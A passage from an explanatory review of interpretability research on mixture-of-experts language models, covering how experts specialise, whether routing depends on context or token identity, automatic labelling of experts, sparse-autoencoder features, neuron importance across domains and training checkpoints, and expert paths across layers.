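$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

| Experts needed to cover 80% of use | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|
| 80% (perfectly even use) | 67% |
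| 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 14% |

60% would be no better than chance if a layer used its experts almost evenly, but more than four times the chance level if a quarter of the experts did 80% of the work. The paper does not report the sizes of the sets, so the chance level is unknown. Bar Joseph and colleagues found uneven use in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would put chance nearer the bottom of the table, but they used different texts.

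The paper also doesn't compare solutions to different problems by different authors. If such pairs overlapped by 45%, a shared problem would add 15 points and so would a shared author, but if they overlapped by 60%, neither would add anything by itself. The abstract says that different authors' solutions to one problem overlap no more than solutions to "entirely different questions", but the solutions to those different questions had the same author, which probably raised their overlap.

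Authors must differ systematically, because two attempts by one author at the same problem differ only through random sampling and overlap far more than attempts by different authors. One model might write "wait" and check each step, while another writes a few lines of formulas. They might also use different methods, such as coordinates and pure geometry, so the mathematical content of two solutions need not be the same, although Wang and colleagues call it "identical".

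An author's style counts as context for routing, because all the preceding text can affect the hidden state of the next token. But style also changes which tokens appear, so vocabulary is a confound here, as it is in counts by domain. Comparing the routing of words that all the authors use would separate the effect of context from that of vocabulary. All the solutions are competition mathematics, so the result concerns differences within one domain and does not show whether experts distinguish mathematics from law.

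### Experts that help a model use a supplied passage

Some experts might specialise in using context, whatever its subject. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that help a model answer from a passage in the prompt. In one of their examples, the passage says the first person on the moon was "Paul", so the correct answer is Paul.

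They argue that load balancing stops the original router from showing which experts suit a task best, so they retrained only the routers, using questions with passages. For each expert, they measured the share of tokens in each text for which the new router selected it, then averaged those shares over texts. They called the top few experts in each layer "context-faithful experts". The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, before and after retraining. SQuAD has ordinary passages, while the passages in NQ-Swap contradict what the model may have memorised.

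| Model | SQuAD, before and after | NQ-Swap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.6%, 80.5% | 28.1%, 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.2%, 83.6% | 27.4%, 82.2% |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 45.8%, 80.5% | 42.8%, 71.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.1%, 49.6% | 16.3%, 64.1% |

The experts did not change, so they could already support much better answers. The original router did not make full use of them. But some of the gain probably comes from the form of the answers, because a correct answer inside a full sentence does not count as an exact match. Before retraining, OLMoE scored 49.4 on SQuAD by a measure that gives credit for shared words, nearly twice its exact-match score.

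MemoTrap tests whether models repeat memorised text and includes no passage, yet router retraining also raised OLMoE's accuracy on it from 56.6% to 89.0%. The gain is therefore not specific to passages, and retraining a router may simply find experts that are useful for whatever task it is trained on.

Bai and colleagues also set the routing weights of the context-faithful experts to zero in the retrained models. Exact-match scores on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM, more than when they blocked the same number of experts favoured by the original router. The retrained models therefore depend on the context-faithful experts, but this is weak evidence that those experts have a special role. They are by definition the experts that the retrained router uses most, so blocking them removes more of the computation.

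Their training results also count against a special role for the context-faithful experts. When they trained these experts further in OLMoE, exact-match scores on five datasets were within 1.5 points of the scores from training experts chosen with the original router. On NQ-Swap, training the experts chosen with the original router gave the higher score.

In *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2024) looked for similar experts without retraining. They gave Mixtral models questions with and without retrieved documents, padded the shorter prompts to equal length, and compared the experts selected at the last token. Some experts were more active with documents in every dataset. Favouring such experts in Mixtral 8x7B raised accuracy from 50.7% to 52.2% on one dataset and from 89.3% to 90.7% on another, where the gain was four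 correct answers out of 300. Suppressing them lowered accuracy less than suppressing random experts did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the random sets included experts needed for any task.

If there are experts for using passages, their selection depends on context, because the router favours them when a passage is present. But if they do the same job with every passage, their role could still be intrinsic, like that of an expert for opening brackets after function names. Bai and colleagues found that the use of context-faithful experts differed so much between datasets that texts from each formed a separate cluster, which suggests that the subject or style of the passage matters. They also found that a router retrained on one dataset improved answers on the others, which suggests a shared skill, though that skill might be giving short answers.

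The best sign that the experts share a function is that the retrained models' later layers attended more to the passage, especially to the answer within it. Experts do not perform attention, but their outputs change the hidden states that attention uses in the next layer. Across versions with different numbers of retrained layers, the increase in attention to the answer had a correlation of 0.95 with the gain in accuracy. However, these results show only the effect of the whole retrained router on one dataset, NQ-Swap. To show that particular experts have a stable role, researchers would need to identify them on one kind of passage, block them on another, and compare the drop in performance with that from blocking other experts that are used equally often.

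## Describing an expert's role in words

Bai and colleagues chose a skill and then searched for experts that had it. Automatic labelling starts with an expert instead. A researcher collects texts that the expert is active in and asks a language model to describe what the texts have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict which other texts the expert is active in.

The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of texts predicted to be active that really are) with recall $R$ (the share of active texts that the prediction finds):

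$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A description that matches three in ten of the texts on which the expert is active, and no other texts, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 score of 0.46.

Two papers from 2026 used this method and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Herbst and colleagues found that a short sentence can describe most experts, because each has one narrow job. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde found that a typical expert handles many largely unrelated kinds of input. Both groups studied OLMoE, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

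### Neurons that respond to one concept

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern across many neurons. They expected less of this in experts and used sparse probing to test it.

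One study tested 58 concepts, such as "adverb" or "inside a LaTeX fraction", using 5,000 tokens for each, half of which fitted the concept. For each concept, it trained a simple classifier on only the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves. If the classifier works with $k = 1$, the concept has something close to its own neuron. One neuron was often enough for a near-perfect score in six mixture-of-experts models, but usually not in six ordinary (dense) models. The gap shrank as $k$ rose towards 64. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts for each token, had neurons that matched single concepts less cleanly than those in models that select a smaller fraction.

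The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. The researchers kept the best result from any layer and any expert, and OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons to search, compared with 350,000 in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, which the router may already have sorted by concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens were adverbs, a classifier that always answered "adverb" would score 0.95, unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens first.

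Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, that alone would not give an expert a single role. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, which could respond to 1,024 unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues argue that this does not happen because the router sends each expert related inputs, but *RouterInterp* disputes that the router does this.

### Labels from an expert's strongest moments

To label experts, Herbst and colleagues first needed a measure of how active an expert is. Since a selected expert may output almost nothing, they multiplied the routing weight by the length of the expert's output vector, and scored each text by its strongest token:

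$$\text{score}(\text{text}, i) = \max_{\text{tokens } h} \; g_i(h)\,\|E_i(h)\|.$$

They ran two million tokens of the Pile through each model in snippets of 32 tokens and kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets for each expert. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these snippets, along with the next tokens the expert promoted when it was most strongly active, and had it write a label. They identified those tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix directly to an intermediate vector. A second run of Gemini then judged ten more of the 40 snippets, mixed with ten snippets from other experts in the same layer.

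The researchers labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many of Qwen's scored above 0.9. One OLMoE expert predicts closing braces in LaTeX formulas. Another, in layer 1, completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine", and a third promotes patent vocabulary. A Qwen expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. From such examples, the researchers conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, some of which occur in only one subject, rather than specialising in broad subjects or processing single tokens.

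They also checked whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For ten randomly chosen experts in each of three OLMoE layers, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the label alone. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" the target. The researchers estimated how much each of the layer's 64 experts contributed to the target's score, and in most cases the labelled expert ranked in the top eight. In 80% of the prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert.

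Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE selects eight experts and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. The 80% is hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear which tokens it covers. If it covers only the trigger word, an average expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time by chance, so the label would have had no visible effect. If it covers every token of a ten-token prompt, an average expert would go unselected on all ten about 26% of the time by chance, and 80% would be impressive.

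The more basic limit is that the test cases come from the label, so they can confirm that an expert has the use described but cannot reveal any other use.

### Scores for what goes in and what comes out

Herbst and colleagues wanted a check that did not depend on written labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into $c$ clusters of similar tokens, with $c$ ranging from 10 to 5,000. If $P$ is the distribution of one expert's tokens over these clusters, $Q$ is the average distribution for the layer, $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and $H$ is entropy in bits, the expert's score is

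$$S = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P) + H(Q)\big).$$

The score is 0 for an expert that matches the layer average and 1 for an expert that shares no clusters with it, before subtracting the score that a random sample of the same size would get. Routing specialisation is based on counts of the tokens an expert received, and functional specialisation is based on counts of the tokens its output promoted, according to the logit lens.

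| OLMoE expert | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX braces (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The expert for role-playing games shows how a stable role can depend on context. Its routing score is low because most of the tokens it receives are common words such as "and", "of" and "into". But in text about games it promotes words such as "raid", "dungeon" and "Damage". The routing score depends only on which tokens arrive, not on what came before them, so it doesn't measure this dependence on context, which matters most here. The expert for names, by contrast, has distinctive input but varied output. Its label also seems to overstate what it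 does, since on a closer look the researchers describe it as a detector of letter patterns, active on fragments such as "iy" and "awa" whatever the name means.

In the late layers of OLMoE, functional scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But dividing the same tokens more finely can't lower this kind of score, so we should expect some increase for any expert. The coarse clusters also don't correspond to subjects. The example they give at the coarsest level is a cluster of word stems, including "analys" and "synth". An expert could therefore specialise in biology and still have a low score with 10 clusters.

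The functional score's advantage over the labels is that it covers ordinary tokens, not only the strongest ones. A high value therefore suggests that the LaTeX expert promotes an unusual set of tokens across much of its input. It does not show that the set has a single theme, because the formula does not account for similarity between clusters. An expert that promoted closing braces and the names of spices could score as high as one that promoted closing braces and closing brackets.

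### What a sparse autoencoder adds

*RouterInterp* approaches the question from the input side. Its sparse autoencoders reduce a hidden state $x$ to a short list of active features, and then rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f,$$

where $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and the rebuilt version. For gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* uses autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active on each token. Since so few are active at a time, each tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as words for injuries. This suits routing well, because a linear router applied to a sum of features gives a sum of scores, one for each feature.

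The table compares how well the current token, the current and previous tokens together, and the features predict which experts gpt-oss-20b selects, measured by average F1 across experts.

| Layer | Token alone | Token and previous token | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

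At layer 4, two adjacent tokens predict routing almost as well as the features do. By layer 12 they predict it only half as well as the features, so most of the features' predictive power there comes from something other than the last two tokens. This fits Hayashi and colleagues' finding that context influences routing more towards the middle layers. The low figure at layer 16 is probably due to the autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden states less accurately at that layer than at any other tested.

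In layer 11 of OLMoE, the token alone scores 0.56 and the features score 0.74. Routing therefore depends more on token identity in OLMoE than in the middle of gpt-oss-20b, though features still add a good deal.

### One subject or several unrelated ones

Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so every expert must handle several. The researchers call these categories micro-domains and set out two hypotheses about how they are grouped. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related. For example, one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery, and so specialise in medicine. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are unrelated, so one expert might handle diseases, legal citations and the names of sailing knots.

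They offer two arguments for expecting the superposed arrangement. One is that if an expert uses the same neurons for two features and both are present in one token, each interferes with the expert's response to the other. Diseases and surgery often occur together, while diseases and sailing knots rarely do, so an expert can share neurons between diseases and sailing knots with little interference. This is plausible, but related inputs often need related processing, and an expert that served all of medicine could learn that processing once. The argument does not establish which effect is larger.

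The other argument concerns load balancing. A small training batch may contain only a few subjects, so a loss that spreads the batch evenly over all the experts forces each subject to be divided among many of them. Unless the loss is computed on smaller portions of the batch, this argument fits OLMoE poorly, because its batches contain about four million tokens and must cover many subjects. The argument also allows a third arrangement, in which an expert receives the verbs of every subject. Such an expert would help to spread each subject evenly and still have one coherent role, which is close to how Herbst and colleagues describe experts.

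### Eleven clusters of meaning

To test the hypotheses, the researchers identified the features that most influence each expert's selection. They estimated how far an expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it must exceed to be selected, would fall without each feature. They preferred features that raised the margin mainly on tokens the expert received, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

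They then had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would fill one cluster. The chance figure of about 17 assumes 50 equally large clusters and random assignment:

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The average of about 11 for gpt-oss-20b comes from layer 20, and layer 15 of OLMoE had nearly the same average, 10.8. *RouterInterp* takes an average so far above 1 as evidence for superposed specialisation, and the fact that it is below 16.6 as a sign that experts keep some coherence.

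The first conclusion is safer than the second, because random assignment produces fewer distinct clusters when the clusters are unequal in size. If five clusters together held 60% of the features, random assignment would produce about 12 distinct clusters, and the experts would look almost random. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a proper baseline.

The number 11 may also overstate how many jobs an expert has. Suppose an expert handles the comma before a new clause, and its features are "comma in a court ruling", "comma in a recipe" and "comma in a match report". Sorting by meaning could put these in three clusters, although the expert does the same job in each. The paper leaves open whether experts group inputs that resemble each other or inputs that need the same operation.

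Some of the combinations are hard to explain this way, however. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b is active on words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister", and on words for electronic components, such as "diode" and "resistor". It is also active on the ends of brand names and on several kinds of code and notation. Another expert is active on directives in C programs and on the names of herbs and spices. A common operation may link injuries to electronic components, but nobody has proposed one.

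### Two scores on the same model

The researchers turned 45 features per expert into a written description. For each feature, they showed a language model texts where the feature and the expert were both active, and texts where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. This contrast between similar inputs encourages the model to describe the context as well as the token.

On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. That is an improvement of about 65%, although the conference abstract of *RouterInterp* gives 57%. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Two people also judged 150 examples from gpt-oss-20b. The scoring model agreed with a person 86% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This agreement supports the scoring but does not test whether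 the descriptions are complete.

They then applied Herbst and colleagues' labelling method to OLMoE and evaluated the labels using their own scoring method. The average score was 0.305, lower than the average for the list of frequent tokens, and 19% of the experts scored exactly zero. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but the two evaluations differ at almost every step.

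| | Herbst and colleagues | *RouterInterp* |
|---|---|---|
| Description requested | One sentence of 3 to 12 words | As many distinct uses as the texts show |
| Positive test examples | 10 of the expert's 40 strongest snippets | 15 texts with at least one token sent to the expert |
| Negative test examples | 10 snippets in which other experts were strongly active | 85 random texts with no token sent to the expert |
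| Score for always answering "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The mix of positive and negative examples explains part of the gap. A label that matched 80% of active texts and 20% of inactive ones would score 0.80 on a test with ten of each, but only 0.55 with 15 active and 85 inactive. The descriptions of gpt-oss-20b in *RouterInterp* had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. With the same rates of hits and false alarms, they would score about 0.72 on a balanced test.

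But the mix cannot fully explain the average of 0.305. A label that scores 0.80 on the balanced test would score at least 0.41 on the other test, with the worst case being a label that accepts every active text and half of the inactive ones. The test in *RouterInterp* also used different language models, gave the scorer stricter instructions, and used ordinary activations of the expert instead of its strongest ones.

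### What the strongest moments leave out

An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens, or 250,000 of the two million that Herbst and colleagues used. Its label is based on 20 snippets chosen from the top 40. Suppose the expert adds a vector of length 5 for one token in a thousand and of length 2 for the rest. The 250 tokens with the longer vector would fill all 40 places, and the label would not cover the other 99.9% of the tokens the expert receives. Testing the label on ten more snippets from the same 40 could not reveal the omission.

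The closing-brace expert may be a case of this. Its label has a perfect score, yet Herbst and colleagues explain the expert's low routing score by noting that it receives all kinds of tokens. The 19% of labels that scored zero in *RouterInterp* matched no ordinary text, and the paper found them too narrow.

Other uses sometimes show up even among the strongest snippets. One OLMoE expert in layer 11 has a label about completing abbreviations, because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 snippets. The rest included "j" before "ungle", "An" before "swers" and the drive letters of file paths. The label didn't cover these and scored 0.46. The label for a layer 13 expert covers video game mechanics, music structures and academic studies. Gemini was told to give a single hypothesis and find a common thread across all the examples, which further hid such cases.

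An expert can score low because its label is too narrow, even if it has only one use. A Qwen expert scored 0.30 because its label mentioned only philosophical, legal and logical propositions, but the expert was active on explanations of every kind.

In contrast, the method in *RouterInterp* aims to describe every distinct use of an expert, and its longer descriptions have more chances to match a text. The extra length gives it an advantage over a 12-word label but does not guarantee a better score, because each added use can also cause false alarms. The method also counts every selection equally, so if the router sends "resistor" to an expert that has almost no effect on that word, the description still includes electronics.

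One score therefore measures what an expert does when its output is large, and the other measures when the router selects it. Both papers could be right if an expert has one important role and a dozen minor ones. A researcher could test this by measuring the average size of the expert's output in each role, which neither paper reports.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with about a million features to the output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It describes an expert by the features the expert adds, not by the tokens it receives, and claims fine-grained specialisation in its title. In its instructions to the labelling model, the paper states that "a few experts carry several unrelated themes at once", which suggests that most do not. If so, experts may be more coherent in what they add than in what they receive, but the remark is guidance for labelling and not a measured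 result.

Because of the negative examples used, neither score shows whether a description can tell two uses of the same word apart. Herbst and colleagues use snippets that strongly activate other experts, and these are probably easy to tell apart from the positives. *RouterInterp* uses texts in which no token is routed to the expert. If an expert received a random eighth of all tokens, only about 1.4% of 32-token texts would meet this condition, so the negatives are probably far from the expert's usual material. *RouterInterp* does contrast different uses of the same word when writing descriptions, but not when scoring them.

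### Several fixed uses or a changing role

Expert 2 of gpt-oss-20b handles both injuries and electronic components, so it might look like an expert in injuries on hospital records and an expert in electronic components on patents, even though its role is the same in both. An expert whose role changed with context would do one thing with "resistor" in a patent and something unrelated with it in a school textbook.

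If an expert has a fixed list of uses, a description written from some texts should also work on new ones. The descriptions in *RouterInterp* do, scoring 0.49 and 0.60, whereas always answering "active" would score 0.26. This favours experts with several fixed uses over experts whose roles change, at least in terms of which inputs they receive. The evidence is less decisive because the new texts came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test could not show whether a use that held in web pages and papers also held in conversations with a chatbot.

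The descriptions also miss more than a third of the active texts on gpt-oss-20b. Increasing the list from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the average description but raised its score by only 0.03. The missed texts could involve rare uses, patterns that are hard to put into words, or routing that depends on context in ways no fixed list captures.

What experts do with their inputs is less certain, because *RouterInterp* does not examine outputs. An expert's output can vary without its role changing. For example, the role-playing expert in OLMoE promotes "hit" after "Strength and Constitution" and "dungeon" after "go into", but in both places it is supplying the vocabulary of games.

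## Neurons inside experts and paths across layers

*RouterInterp* found an expert in gpt-oss-20b that handles both injuries and electronic components. This mixture is easier to explain if specialisation occurs in groups of neurons inside the expert or in paths across layers. One group of neurons might respond to "bruised" and another to "diode", and the next layer might send the two words to different experts. Researchers have tested both ideas by ranking the neurons inside experts and following tokens from layer to layer.

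### Ranking neurons by what they add

When an expert processes a token, each of its neurons adds one vector to the layer's output. The vector is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$, multiplied by the neuron's activity and by the expert's routing weight. The column doesn't change after training, so only the vector's size and sign vary from token to token.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues rank neurons by the size of these contributions. Let $g_i(t)$ be the routing weight of expert $i$ for token $t$, or zero if the router does not select it. Let $a_{ij}(t)$ be the activity of the expert's neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ that neuron's column. The neuron's importance for a collection of texts $D$ is

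$$I_{ij}(D) = \|w_{ij}\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2}.$$

Suppose the column has length 2 and the expert processes two tokens, each with a routing weight of 0.5. If the neuron's activity is 3 on one token and 4 on the other, its importance is $2\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2^2} = 5$. The score rises with both the number of tokens that reach the expert and the neuron's response to each one. It measures the size of the neuron's contribution rather than its usefulness, since large contributions from two neurons might cancel each other out.

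They applied the formula to OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four Qwen models, using nine kinds of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each came in two formats, free text and multiple-choice questions, and the ninth kind was code. They split the 128 documents of each kind in half, and for each half they kept the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer (4,096 of 65,536 in OLMoE).

The two halves of one kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model. Different kinds of text shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share 6.25%. Both halves came from the same datasets, so some of the overlap may reflect a dataset's style rather than its subject. Format also made a large difference. Across several set sizes, free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two halves in the same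 format.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also removed the top 10% of neurons for each kind of text and tested the models on matching tasks. The six models originally scored between 37% and 98% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and removing the neurons for code reduced all six scores to zero. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points on any task.

The models clearly need these neurons, but the test does not show that they matter only for code. The sets included neurons that also ranked highly for other kinds of text, and the researchers did not test, for example, whether removing the code neurons made medical answers worse. Neurons with large contributions should also matter more than random ones for almost any task. One comparison does suggest that some neurons have specific roles. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons for Chinese free text lowered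 the score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 84% to 77%, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%.

### What routing alone could explain

A domain's top neurons are concentrated in a few experts. In each layer, the 10% of experts with the most top neurons held 42% to 74% of them. So two domains could have different top neurons just because the router sends them to different experts.

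To test this, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues calculated how much two domains would overlap if every expert's neurons had the same order of importance in both. Suppose an expert contributes 30 neurons to the top set for medicine and 20 to the top set for code. If the order is the same, all 20 are among the 30. With $c_i(A)$ for the number of neurons that expert $i$ contributes to the top set for domain $A$, and $k$ for the size of each set, the overlap would be

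$$O_{\text{same order}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \min\big(c_i(A),\, c_i(B)\big).$$

This is also the largest overlap possible with those numbers of neurons per expert. It was 29% to 49%, while the observed overlap was 15% to 24%. Some of the shortfall is sampling noise, since even two halves of the same kind of text don't share all their neurons. But they do share most of them, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Even when two domains use the same expert, they tend to use different neurons within it.

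In a separate test, the researchers adjusted each neuron's importance for the number of tokens its expert received. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap narrowed from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40. The number of tokens therefore explains part of the difference between domains, and the response to each token explains much of the rest.

Neither test shows that an expert treats the same token differently in different contexts. The router controls which tokens an expert receives and how many. An expert that receives "bruised" from medical text and "diode" from a repair manual will use different neurons for the two texts, even if its response to each word never changes.

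### The same tokens in nine kinds of text

As a further control for this problem, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues recalculated each neuron's importance using only token types that occur in both halves of all nine kinds of text. Just 6 to 11 types qualified, depending on the model, and they made up 9% to 16% of the tokens.

| Model | Overlap within and across kinds, all tokens | Overlap within and across kinds, shared types | Share of the gap retained |
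|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66%, 16% | 72%, 29% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66%, 20% | 73%, 30% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66%, 19% | 73%, 30% | 90.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70%, 19% | 75%, 33% | 82.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58%, 15% | 74%, 36% | 87.8% |
| OLMoE | 74%, 24% | 86%, 48% | 73.9% |

Overlap between domains rose in every model, so vocabulary explains some of the difference between them. But 74% to 91% of the original gap remained, which the researchers attribute to context.

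That range may be too high for ordinary words. The paper does not list the shared types, but since they also occur in code and Chinese text, they are probably punctuation marks, digits, line breaks and perhaps a few function words such as "the". These tokens have little meaning of their own, so their hidden states probably depend more on context than those of words like "penicillin" or "mortgage".

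The control also doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary, because it fixes the list of token types but not their proportions. If the shared tokens were mostly line breaks in code and mostly digits in mathematics, the top neurons would differ even if each token type used the same neurons in both domains. Comparing one token type at a time would remove this problem.

The control with shared types also does not hold the expert fixed. A comma may go to one expert in a medical text and another in a program, so the control cannot show by itself that a selected expert does different work in different contexts. The same-order test compares neurons within experts, but it includes all the different tokens each expert receives. Nobody has combined the two, for example by applying the same-order test to commas alone.

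Based on the evidence so far, a selected expert probably uses partly different neurons for the same token in different contexts. This would change the expert's output, because each neuron adds its own fixed vector, but it would not always change the expert's function. For example, Herbst and colleagues' role-playing expert might use different neurons to promote "dungeon" and "raid".

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

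If neurons specialise more than experts do, an expert could hold neurons for several domains, and the router could still prefer to send it tokens from those domains. To look for this pattern, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues took the neurons that were in the top set for only one of the nine kinds of text. They then measured whether each expert held more than its share of them:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{domain's share of the expert's single-domain neurons}}{\text{domain's share of the layer's single-domain neurons}}.$$

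If medical neurons make up 40% of an expert's single-domain neurons but only 10% of the layer's, the expert's enrichment ratio for medicine is 4. An expert counted as enriched for a domain if this ratio was above 1 by more than chance would explain. On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for any one domain, and they held 66% to 83% of its single-domain neurons. With nine domains, the average expert was therefore enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 of them.

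Experts with higher enrichment for a domain also tended to receive more tokens from that domain in new documents. The median rank correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across models. (The paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71, which matches a version of the score without routing weights.) Some of this correlation is built into the method. When an expert receives many medical tokens, its neurons accumulate more importance on medical text, so more of them enter the medical set. Adjusting for the number of tokens each expert received reduced the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.38.

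The remaining link is modest, but it helps explain why routing counts can show preferences for a domain even when no expert is dedicated to one. It would also fit the mixed experts in *RouterInterp*. However, categories as broad as medicine and code cannot show whether a single expert uses separate neurons for injuries and electronic components.

### Neurons that keep changing rank in training

Xue and colleagues inferred from OpenMoE that routing settles early in training. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues asked whether the neurons inside experts also settle during training. They ranked neurons by importance in successive saved versions of OLMoE and OpenMoE, then ranked experts by the total importance of their neurons.

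Expert rankings changed less than neuron rankings from one checkpoint to the next. The median rank correlation was 0.990 for experts and 0.939 for neurons in OLMoE, and 0.916 and 0.842 in OpenMoE. The small changes in neuron rankings added up, so the correlation between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

Experts have a built-in advantage in this comparison because an OLMoE expert's total covers 1,024 neurons, whose fluctuations partly cancel. The expert rankings were not very stable over the whole of pre-training either, with correlations of 0.43 in OLMoE and 0.53 in OpenMoE. When the researchers ranked experts by the number of tokens each received, the correlation for OpenMoE was only 0.19. This need not conflict with the stable routes that Xue and colleagues found for particular tokens, because OpenMoE used its experts fairly evenly,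 and small changes in token counts can reorder experts that are nearly tied.

Better evidence comes from periods when routing hardly changed. The researchers compared successive versions of OLMoE, one layer and one kind of text at a time. In 240 of these comparisons, at most 5% of the traffic moved between experts, but the correlation between the two versions' neuron rankings was below 0.90. Both conditions also held on new documents in 209 of the 240 cases. So the neurons that matter inside an expert can change even when its share of the traffic barely changes.

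The separation between domains appeared early. After 20 billion tokens, 0.4% of OLMoE's pre-training, two halves of the text from one domain shared 71% of their top neurons, while texts from different domains shared 21%. This gap of about 50 percentage points barely moved afterwards, although many of each domain's top neurons changed. Most of these changes happened during pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, caused further change, but later stages caused almost none.

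### Most paths occur only once

A token's expert path is the sequence of experts it goes to across layers. Studies of paths usually record only the top-ranked expert in each layer. This gives each token a single path but leaves out most of the selected experts in models that choose four or eight per layer.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with 16 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows $16^{24}$ possible paths, or about $10^{29}$. They traced 7.18 million tokens through an ordinary model of this kind and observed 6.26 million different paths. Since every repeated path accounts for at least two tokens, at least 5.3 million tokens, or about three-quarters, took a path that no other token followed.

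Gu and colleagues found that some paths repeat, which is evidence of structure because random routing would produce practically no repeats. They also describe the tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths, but this is weaker evidence, since seven million tokens can take at most seven million paths under any routing. Of the clearly specialised paths they give as examples, some mostly process punctuation, and others process people's names, words for time, or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". In a related experiment, forcing tokens onto a few hundred frequent paths barely affected accuracy.

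These groups are evidence that a path reflects the type of word, but not that it reflects context. The researchers identified the categories from word lists and spelling patterns, so "said" counts as a verb of speech wherever it appears. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) instead tests what a path contains by training a small neural network to predict each token's part of speech from its selected experts in every layer. Even a perfect score could come largely from token identity, because many words have only one common part of speech. A more informative test would use words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb.

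### Three routes for a colon

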